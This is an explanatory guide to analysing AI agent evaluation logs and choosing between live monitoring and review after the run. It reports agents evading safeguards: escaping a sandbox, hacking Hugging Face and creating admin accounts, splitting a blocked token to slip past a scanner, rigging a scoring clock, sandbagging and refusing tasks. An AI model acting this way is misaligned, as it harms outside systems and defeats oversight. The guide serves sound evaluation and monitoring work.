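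Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs have a certain problem, and a flag marks 60% of those runs and 5% of the others.

| | With the problem | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | about 50 | about 56 |
| Not flagged | 4 | about 940 | about 944 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about one in nine flagged runs has the problem, because runs without the problem outnumber runs with it 99 to 1. The flag is still useful, since reading the 56 flagged runs turns up six cases, while reading 56 runs at random would turn up about half a case on average.

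The four cases the flag missed are harder to find. If the evaluator reads 100 unflagged runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 36%. The sample will therefore most likely contain none, even though the flag missed 40% of the cases.

If an evaluator reads a random sample of 100 unflagged transcripts and finds no case of the problem, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate among unflagged runs is below about 3%, or fewer than about 27 runs. If the rate were 3%, a sample of that size would miss every case only about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 270 transcripts. A 3% limit may be good enough for a problem that matters only when it is common, such as a missing code library, but not for an agent that deletes files without permission, where one case is a serious finding.

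This calculation assumes readers recognise the problem whenever they see it. If they overlook a fifth of cases, the limit rises from 3% to almost 4%. It also requires a random sample, so runs the evaluator picked for their unusual metrics don't count towards the 100. In its study of cybersecurity transcripts, UK AISI acknowledged that it had no such sampling procedure and recommended one for future work.

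### From a suspicion to a scanner

The worked example in *Seven simple steps* began with unexpectedly low scores on cybersecurity tasks. Researchers read some low-scoring transcripts and saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed refusals in other words. They then wrote a language-model scanner that assigns each transcript to one of four categories:

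- no refusal, if the agent earnestly tries to solve the task
- partial refusal, if it refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, if it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, if it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The researchers tried the scanner on ten transcripts before running it on more. This was sensible because the scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity task in a transcript instead of grading it, so they had to rewrite the prompt.

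Long transcripts need more preparation because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. One remedy is to split the transcript into pieces. METR (2025) does this in its monitors and repeats the first five messages at the start of every piece so that the monitor always has the task description. With a split transcript, however, a monitor may miss cheating if the agent finds an answer file in one piece and submits its contents six pieces later. False alarms also add up. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of pieces, independently of each other, it will wrongly flag about 18% of 20-piece runs. The evaluator should therefore measure accuracy for whole runs, even if the monitor works on pieces.

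The finest way to split a transcript is to scan one message at a time. UK AISI labelled its cybersecurity transcripts this way after finding that scans of whole transcripts were less reliable. This works well for statements that make sense on their own, such as a claim that the task can't be solved, but it would miss a contradiction between an agent's plan and its actions, because those are in different messages.

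Filtering by message type shortens the text further. A search for missing commands needs only the tool outputs, and a search for refusals needs mainly the model's messages and tool calls. But filters can remove essential context. Meridian Labs' open-source scanning tool, *Inspect Scout*, leaves out system messages by default when it converts messages to text, according to its documentation. If the system message contains the rule that an agent broke, a scanner using this default can't recognise the violation. Kirgis and colleagues note more generally that anyone looking for cheating needs the agent's full instructions.

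A scanner should also cite the passage behind each label. *Seven simple steps* reports that scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and that requiring citations reduces this. Inspect Scout numbers the messages and links each finding to those the scanner cites, so a reviewer can check it in a minute or two instead of reading the whole run. Citations don't help reviewers find cases the scanner missed.

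### Accuracy on refusals, cheating and sandbagging

Scanners can be very accurate on simple patterns. On 400 samples, the refusal scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 at detecting whether the agent refused, and 99.0% accuracy at sorting samples into four categories. These figures are less reliable than they look, because a researcher on the project supplied the labels, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also seem to have measured these scores before they widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, which is probably the hardest kind to recognise.

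METR's results are a better guide to harder patterns. METR had been using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations but had no set of known cases to test them on, so it built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of software and research tasks. METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them, of which 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed behaviour that could undermine an evaluation. METR tested its monitors on reward hacking (getting a good score by bypassing the task's constraints) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model could).

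At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of benign runs, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that is roughly what its staff can review during an evaluation. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors hardly changed detection of reward hacking but worsened detection of sandbagging. Reward hacking usually appears in the code, while the agent's reasoning may be the only place it reveals that it is holding back.

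The sandbagging figure probably overstates how well the monitors work. METR found no natural examples of serious sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, then had another model remove references to those instructions from the reasoning. Much of the remaining reasoning was still blatant, including an agent's plan to imitate a weaker model by making errors. METR thinks subtle sandbagging might be impossible to detect in a single transcript and might only show up when an agent's results are compared across many tasks. The reward-hacking examples are more realistic, but only 103 are natural, so those estimates are noisy.

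Monitors also missed obvious cases. One agent, tasked with making a program run faster, changed the clock that the scoring script used so that a thousand seconds would register as one. A comment in its code called this a "performance trick". OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, rated the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers. A plain text search for code that replaces the clock function would have caught it, which is a good reason to run keyword searches alongside a language model. METR expects better prompts and more capable models to improve the results considerably.

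In the example with 1,000 runs, a monitor as good as METR's best on reward hacking would catch about 9 of the 10 cases if it scanned every run, and reviewers would have 58 runs to read. If it scanned only the 56 runs that the metric had flagged, reviewers would have about 8 to read, of which 5 would be real cases, but the monitor could not catch the four cases that the metric had missed. The second estimate assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the metric.

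### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Locating an agent's mistake is harder than detecting whether a run contains a certain behaviour. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 agent runs on SWE-bench and GAIA, a set of research questions. Four people with software engineering experience marked 841 errors in them. A language model then read each log and had to name the location and type of every error.

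The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of errors on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench logs because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens in raw form.

Later work suggests the method was a large part of the problem. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) compared a single judge with a group of judges that each checked one aspect of a run, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. The single judge located 31% of 281 errors from the GAIA runs, or 49% when given a description of how the agent worked, while the group located 86%. But some judges in the group raised many false alarms, and the paper recommends the plan-following judge mainly for debugging, where a person reviews every flag.

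*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) went further and judged each recorded operation separately.

| Method | Errors located, GAIA | Errors located, SWE-bench | Location and type right, GAIA | Location and type right, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log | 55% | 24% | 18% | 5% |
| Each operation judged separately | 82% | 86% | 62% | 64% |

With separate judgements, accuracy no longer fell on the longer SWE-bench logs. Newer models may account for some of the gain, but recent frontier models given whole logs in the same study did worse on every measure. The lesson for evaluators is to ask narrow questions about small parts of a run. More than a third of the errors in the best results still had the wrong location or type, so a person should confirm the diagnosis before anyone repairs a tool or rewrites a task.

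A score for locating errors means little without a simple guess to compare it with. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older model, the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 of the TRAIL runs. GPT-4o picked a step within two steps of the error in 18% of them. The runs averaged about 32 steps, so a random pick would come that close about 16% of the time. GPT-4o never picked the exact step, whereas always picking the middle step was right in 10% of the GAIA runs and 3% of the SWE-bench runs.

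### Validating the scanner before counting

To validate a scanner, people label a set of transcripts and the evaluator compares their labels with the scanner's. *Seven simple steps* recommends hiding the scanner's output from the labellers and including runs in which the scanner found nothing. An evaluator who checks only flagged runs can measure false alarms but not missed cases. Kirgis and colleagues add that the transcripts should not have been used to refine the scanner's instructions.

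They also recommend a balanced set, with similar numbers of runs from each class. This makes rare behaviour easier to study but changes how often a flag is correct. If half the runs contain reward hacking, 95% of the flags from a monitor with METR's accuracy would be correct, compared with 15% if only 1% of runs contain it. Evaluators who use a balanced set should therefore report the share of reward-hacking runs caught and the share of clean runs wrongly flagged, then recalculate how often a flag is correct at the rate of reward hacking expected in real use.

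Raw agreement can mislead for a similar reason. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a formal check of whether an agent's answer was grounded in its tool results with a language-model judge on 1,917 runs. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs, which sounds respectable. But the formal check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, so both rejected most of them. Two methods that accepted answers at random at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time (0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two raters achieve:

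(77.6 − 75.4) / (100 − 75.4) = 0.09.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *AgentLTL* interprets the result as a sign that the judge applied the formal check's standard and added further requirements. The percentages don't fit that interpretation well, because they imply that only about 38% of the answers the judge accepted had also passed the formal check.

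Once the error rates are known, the evaluator can correct the count. Suppose a scanner catches 87% of cases, has a 5% false-alarm rate and flags 80 of 1,000 runs. If the true number of cases is *x*, then 0.87*x* + 0.05(1,000 − *x*) = 80, so *x* is about 37, less than half the number flagged. The correction becomes unreliable when a behaviour is rare. In this example, a false-alarm rate of 7% instead of 5% would lower the estimate from 37 to about 13.

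Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting successful and failed runs separately. If almost all the cheating occurred in failed runs, it hardly inflated the score. The same comparison can reveal a bad scanner, because a pattern that supposedly causes failure shouldn't be more common in successful runs.

### How log analysis changed the τ-Bench Airline score

The airline study by Kirgis and colleagues went through most of these steps. After choosing transcripts by success rate and reading them, they wrote a rubric that a language model could follow. For each failed run, the judge had to answer these questions in order and stop as soon as the agent turned out to be at fault:

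1. Did the agent break an explicit rule in the airline's policy?
2. Did it ignore something the customer clearly asked for?
3. If it did neither, does the answer key conflict with the policy or the database, or does it assume one reading of an ambiguous request?

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric with access to the policy, the transcript and the answer key. The researchers then checked every task by hand and judged 25 faulty. In nine of these, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, such as a cabin upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

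Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark, raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the average on the faulty tasks was only 1.6%.

Readers may reasonably doubt this increase, because removing the hardest half of any test raises the score. The result depends on whether the tasks were really faulty, and the validation provides fairly good evidence that they were. Kirgis and colleagues learned of Amazon's manual check only after finishing their own, and the two teams agreed on 82% of the tasks. That is only slightly higher than the agreement in *AgentLTL*, but here each team judged about half of the tasks faulty, so the agreement expected by chance is about 50% and kappa is 0.64. The two teams flagged 20 of the same tasks, which is probably the safest count of faulty ones.

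| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that the manual check confirmed | Faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's manual check | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The language models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 good tasks and kept only 15 of the 50. The share of faulty tasks the models found may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers checked the tasks by hand after seeing the automated results, which could have influenced their judgment.

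One objection to using a language model to judge another is that someone then has to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specific behaviour in a limited piece of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The results on TRAIL support this for narrow questions about short passages, but not for a judge that has to find every problem in a whole log.

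### What scanning and reading cost

UK AISI paid about £30, or about 33 pence per run, to run one scanner over 90 failed runs, ten from each of nine models. All of these runs had used up their budget of 2.5 million tokens, so shorter runs would presumably cost less. Each additional pattern required another scan, and the whole set of scans cost about £300.

TRAIL's annotators provide a rough comparison for human reading. Deshpande and colleagues paid them $12.66 per run, and each run took them 30 to 40 minutes. At that rate, 90 runs would take 45 to 60 hours and cost about $1,140. The annotators can't have read everything, since the average GAIA log would take about 15 hours at ordinary reading speed. Much of a raw log is metadata and repeated history, which a person quickly learns to skip. The annotators also looked for every type of error at once, whereas each of UK AISI's scanners looked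 for a single statement.

The main expense in a scanning project is therefore likely to be paying people to check the results. At UK AISI's price, scanning all 1,000 runs in the earlier example would cost about £330, compared with £19 for the 56 flagged ones. Scanning everything would find about four more cases but also leave 50 more transcripts to read, which would take 25 to 33 hours at the annotators' pace. Labelling 100 transcripts to validate the scanner would take another 50 to 67 hours, although deciding whether one pattern is present should be quicker than marking every error. *Seven simple steps* recommends validating again whenever the scanner's model changes, but the evaluator can reuse the labelled transcripts if the pattern's definition stays the same.

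## Choosing between live monitoring and analysis after the run

When someone reviews a transcript after the run, the agent has already acted, and even a quick response may not undo what it did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and report its results only in the company's chat. The task's public rules called for participants to post results on a code-sharing site. After searching for an hour, the agent found a weakness in its sandbox and used it to post its results on that site. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it.

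Live monitoring means checking a run while it is in progress, with the power to stop it. It can prevent harm, but it adds overhead to every run, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a good case for comparing live monitoring with analysis after the run because its public record is unusually detailed. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. Some agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model it never meant to release, and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

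### What each approach offers

A live monitor can help only if a run shows signs of trouble before the damage is done, and failed runs often do. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence that the agent was mistaken appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A live monitor could have stepped in on about 60 of the runs. That is probably an upper limit, because the annotating model read each run to the end and knew that it had failed.

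Intervening during a run doesn't always rescue it. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the mistake came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Stopping a run can still save compute. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents continued the attack days after they had found the correct flag, because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra work couldn't have raised their scores.

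Besides cost, the main drawback of live monitoring is that the monitor has to decide on partial evidence. An agent scanning a network may be doing its task or looking for a way out, and the monitor has to decide whether to stop the run before later steps show which. A wrong stop spoils the measurement because, as with a run stopped by a limit, the evaluator doesn't see what result the agent would have reached.

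When a monitor stops a run, the harness should record a separate end reason. The worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* removes incomplete runs before the analysis. That is sensible for crashes, but if the harness also marked monitor-stopped runs as incomplete, this step would discard the most suspicious runs.

Live monitoring is especially difficult in tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI says its product filters would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, so it ran the test without those filters to measure what the models could do. A monitor for such a test has to allow attacks on the assigned target and block all others.

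Analysis after a run can draw on the whole run and can be repeated with better tools. After the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors, applied them to millions of past runs, and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the research model.

Three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also examined the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. According to METR (2026), they returned in mid-August to analyse a fuller set of transcripts, because their second report had noted that the earlier data was incomplete. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That finding helps in designing the next test, but it isn't needed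 to stop an attack in progress.

Analysis at this scale is expensive. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the researchers used about $400,000 in API credits, or about $330 for each of the roughly 1,200 agents. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading and acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

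### A rule for deciding

Live monitoring is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents per run, *p* · *q* · *L*, exceeds its cost per run, *c* + *f* · *d*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a run includes a harmful act | 0.001 |
| *q* | Chance that the monitor catches the act in time | 0.7 |
| *L* | Loss avoided by catching it | $50,000 or $1,000 |
| *c* | Cost of monitoring one run | $10 |
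| *f* | Share of runs that the monitor stops wrongly | 0.02 |
| *d* | Cost of a spoiled run | $200 |

In this example, monitoring costs $10 + 0.02 × $200 = $14 per run. If a harmful act would cost $50,000, monitoring prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $35 per run, so it is worthwhile. If the act would cost $1,000, monitoring prevents an average loss of only $0.70 per run, so it is not worthwhile. Monitoring breaks even when the act would cost $20,000.

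The monitoring cost depends on the length of the run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers, although the share varies between workloads. At that rate, monitoring would cost $10 for a run with $50 of inference and $100 for a run with $500. The increase from $10 to $100 raises the break-even loss to about $149,000 if nothing else changes.

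The chance of a harmful act is harder to estimate. If an evaluator has reviewed 1,000 similar runs and found no harmful act, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Even at that rate, monitoring would prevent only $2.10 of expected loss per run when a harmful act causes a $1,000 loss, so the decision not to monitor still holds. The decision to monitor when the loss is $50,000 depends more on the estimate, because at a true rate of 0.01%, monitoring would prevent $3.50 of expected loss per run and cost $14.

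Some runs are much riskier than others. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other on an improvised message board. Suppose harmful acts followed the same split, occurred at an overall rate of 0.001 per run, and caused a loss of $50,000 each. Monitoring would prevent about $148 in expected losses per run on the unsolved tasks and $3 on the others. The evaluator could monitor only the unsolved tasks and keep most of the benefit.

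OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board with more reasoning effort available. Task difficulty and reasoning effort are known before a run starts, so an evaluator can use them to choose which runs to monitor.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each run separately, but in the Hugging Face incident, agents on different tasks shared stolen credentials and working methods. One agent's discovery therefore made the other runs more dangerous, and catching the first agent would have prevented far more damage than that agent caused itself.

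It also doesn't specify whose losses count, and an evaluator that counts only its own will monitor too little. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test but had to investigate the intrusion and replace credentials.

The arithmetic isn't useful for very large losses. If an action could cost $100 million, the monitor in the example pays for itself when at least one run in five million includes such an action. Nobody can estimate a rate that low from past runs, so the decision depends on judgement about what the agent can do and access.

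Finally, false stops can make an agent's measured success too low, as well as adding the expense of new runs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, including 50 honest successes on the hardest tasks, and the monitor wrongly stops 20 runs. If the stops are spread evenly across the attempts, the agent loses about one of the 50 successes. But if the monitor misclassifies skilful hacking as an escape attempt, all 20 might be among the 50, and the agent's measured success on the hardest tasks would fall by 40%. Repeating the runs wouldn't fix this, because the monitor would probably stop them again.

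### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's sandboxed agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server that the company ran. Agents used this server as a message board, and then to reach the internet.

| What the agents did | Began | Noticed | Delay | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for each other on the package server | 12 May | Late May | About 2 weeks | An internal team saw an agent doing it |
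| Reached the internet through the server | 26 May | Late May | Days at most | The same team saw it |
| Took over the server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | The server failed and triggered an alert |
| Reached the internet again after repairs | 8 July | 19–20 July | About 12 days | OpenAI investigated a later alert |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | Up to 5 days, 9 days | Both companies had found the same stolen credentials |
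| Took over an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | None, since the alert came first | A security tool flagged unusual account activity |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible for them. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and tool calls but didn't connect them with the intrusion until 20 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly named its models the next day, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

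A faster detector might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had a warning two weeks before it. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a network scan. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other systems. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Information also got lost between teams. When the server failed in July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI repaired the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warnings and failed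 to act on them.

The *q* in the decision rule therefore has to include the chance that someone responds in time. If a monitor detects 90% of harmful acts but staff stop only half of the detected runs before the damage is done, *q* is 0.45. In the worked example, that would raise the break-even loss from $20,000 to about $31,000.

On 19 July, agents kept running for hours after an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, they had begun reading 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and at 16:48 one created an administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the runs that day and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created in the first hours of 20 July. A rule requiring staff to pause the runs within 30 minutes of the alert, unless they could rule out a real problem, would have taken effect more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

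All three alerts came on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July). OpenAI doesn't suggest that this slowed its response, but agents keep working when most staff are away, so a live monitor must either have someone on call or be able to stop a run automatically.

The alerts came from security and server monitoring, which detected a network scan, a failed server and unusual account activity. They are a reason to count external changes, network destinations and permission errors as well as tokens.

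### What OpenAI monitors live

OpenAI already had live monitors before July, but they didn't run on the evaluations in this incident. The company has since extended them.

| Kind of work | Before the incident | New requirement or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning training | Many of the most advanced runs | All runs with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Evaluations | None of those in the incident | All runs with tools, for the same models |
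| Internal coding agents | A significant majority of use | Part of a wider aim to cover all work with tools |
| Other use of Astra-class models | Not stated | All use with tools |

The monitors read the agent's available reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

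An hour is a long time compared with some steps in the attack. On 11 July, three minutes passed between an agent uploading a booby-trapped dataset and a Hugging Face server exposing its secrets. But by then the agents had been back on the internet for more than three days, and one had found working Hugging Face credentials 19 hours earlier. A monitor that recognised the earlier steps would have given people enough time to act.

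OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But it is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar incidents, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also didn't publish a false-alarm rate with the claim. Even with an alert, staff might not have stopped the runs, given what happened on 27 June.

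The monitors may also have less to read in future. Research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and designs its training to make such concealment less likely. Monitors should check actions too, since a harmful request to a server is visible whatever the agent writes about it.

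OpenAI had already used a live monitor to supervise the long-running model that posted its results publicly. In another case, that model tried to use a login token that a security scanner had blocked. It split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the complete token was never exposed to the scanner. Because each step could look acceptable on its own, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alert was false.

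To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. However, one missed command would have ended every process the agent was allowed to end on its machine if it hadn't timed out, which someone whose work was running there might have rated as more severe. The replays couldn't reproduce the original runs exactly, because the agent may act differently each time.

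OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. It was closely monitoring internal use of one model but had no such monitor on its cybersecurity evaluations, which ran with reduced safeguards. The problem was which activity it monitored, at least as much as the technology it used.

### Designs in between

The simplest compromise is to have the harness stop a run when a metric indicates that the run is no longer useful. A rule that ends a run after 100 messages without a successful tool call would have prevented most of the last 1,300 messages in the failed Vending-Bench run. This rule needs no language model and would rarely interrupt good work, but it would be unsuitable for testing whether agents recover from long failures. A rule based on total length would be riskier because some of the longest runs succeed.

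Pausing a run costs less than stopping it. If a pause takes $20 of a reviewer's time and a wrongly stopped run wastes $200, the monitor can raise ten times as many false alarms for the same money. The pause should also stop the task's clock, or the agent may run out of time while waiting for the reviewer. Even then, pauses will harm some runs, for example when a login expires during the wait.

It is better to check a few actions before they happen. OpenAI's coding tool has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. However, it can't prevent harmful actions that need no extra permission.

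A lightweight check on every run can also trigger a more compute-intensive one. In LumiMAS, Solomon and colleagues use an anomaly detector this way. When it raises an alert, one language-model agent classifies the problem and can dismiss it as harmless, and another traces the problem to the agent that caused it.

OpenAI's system is structured similarly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, classifiers monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* adds that the system runs at every token the model generates. Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's internal state, so their first check has to use metrics, network logs or text.

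Monitoring in two stages can be much cheaper than monitoring in one. Suppose a first check costs $0.10 per run and flags 60% of harmful runs and 5% of the others, and the $10 monitor from the earlier example then reads only the flagged runs. If the two stages' errors are unrelated, together they catch 42% of harmful acts and cost $0.80 per run: $0.10 for the first check, $0.50 for the monitor and $0.20 for false stops.

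| Average gain per run, after costs | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $5,000 | Loss of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 monitor on every run | −$13.30 | −$10.50 | $21.00 |
| Cheap check first | −$0.38 | $1.30 | $20.20 |

With these numbers, live monitoring isn't worthwhile for losses below about $1,900. Two stages are best for losses from there up to about $47,000, and above that the stronger monitor should read every run. The middle range is wide because most runs are harmless, and the first check saves the cost of having the stronger monitor read them. The range narrows if the first check misses more harmful runs, as a token count would when an agent makes one unauthorised change.

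Periodic summaries suit runs that last for many hours. If a language model writes 200 words about each hour of a ten-hour run, a person can read the result in about eight minutes. These summaries can show that an agent has drifted from its task, but they are too slow for an attack that takes three minutes. Each claim in a summary should link to the messages behind it, as with a scanner's labels.

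An evaluator who can't monitor live can still review runs soon after they finish. Scanning a transcript takes the same work the next morning as a month later, but the earlier review can prevent harm in later runs. OpenAI trained its research model while agents had the unintended message board and internet access, and the training rewarded some of what they did with that access. Reviewing the May runs promptly would have given OpenAI several weeks to close off the access and correct the training before July.

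### Live coverage or a sealed environment

OpenAI now favours live monitoring of all work in which its models use tools. Its experience partly supports this, because before July it chose which work to monitor and left out the runs that caused the damage. Monitoring everything removes the need to predict which runs are dangerous. It also adds a layer of protection that can still work if the sandbox fails.

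A small evaluator would find it hard to afford an extra 20% for monitoring on every run. OpenAI's overall monitoring cost is unknown because it hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. More coverage also produces more alerts. If a company makes 100,000 runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have to clear 100 false alarms a day, which could take up to 50 hours of work under the 30-minute rule.

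The other approach is to seal the environment and examine the transcripts afterwards. An agent on a machine with no network, no real accounts and no shared services can do little harm, so live monitoring is hard to justify. Because nobody interrupts the agent, the evaluator measures its full ability. This seems the better choice for short coding tasks on a disposable machine.

OpenAI's evaluations relied on isolation too, and its staff had tested the sandbox. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package server, which the evaluators had provided for a legitimate purpose. CAISI's cybersecurity tests also allow package installation, though its setup doesn't necessarily have the same flaws. A flaw in any service that an environment allows can weaken its isolation, and a shared package server also connects runs that should be separate. OpenAI has since removed the server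 from this research environment.

METR emphasises investigating incidents after they happen. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, including the motives behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or review this work. This approach is compatible with live monitoring, which can stop an incident but may leave its cause unexplained.

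The choice depends mostly on which systems the agent can reach. Alerts on network traffic and account changes are worth having unless the agent runs on a fully sealed machine, since they use few resources and don't require anyone to read transcripts. Reading the agent's reasoning and actions live is easiest to justify when a capable model is working on a hard task and might be able to reach other people's systems.

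| Situation | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Short task on a disposable machine with no network or shared services | Automatic limits, then review after the run |
| Sandbox with package installation or another shared service | Live alerts on network and account activity, then review within a day |
| Run that lasts many hours, with little power to cause harm | Automatic stops for stalled runs, periodic summaries |
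| Highly capable model on hacking tasks, even in a sandbox | Live monitor that can pause the run, staff on call |
| Agent with access to real accounts, money or customer data | Approval before irreversible actions, plus a live monitor |
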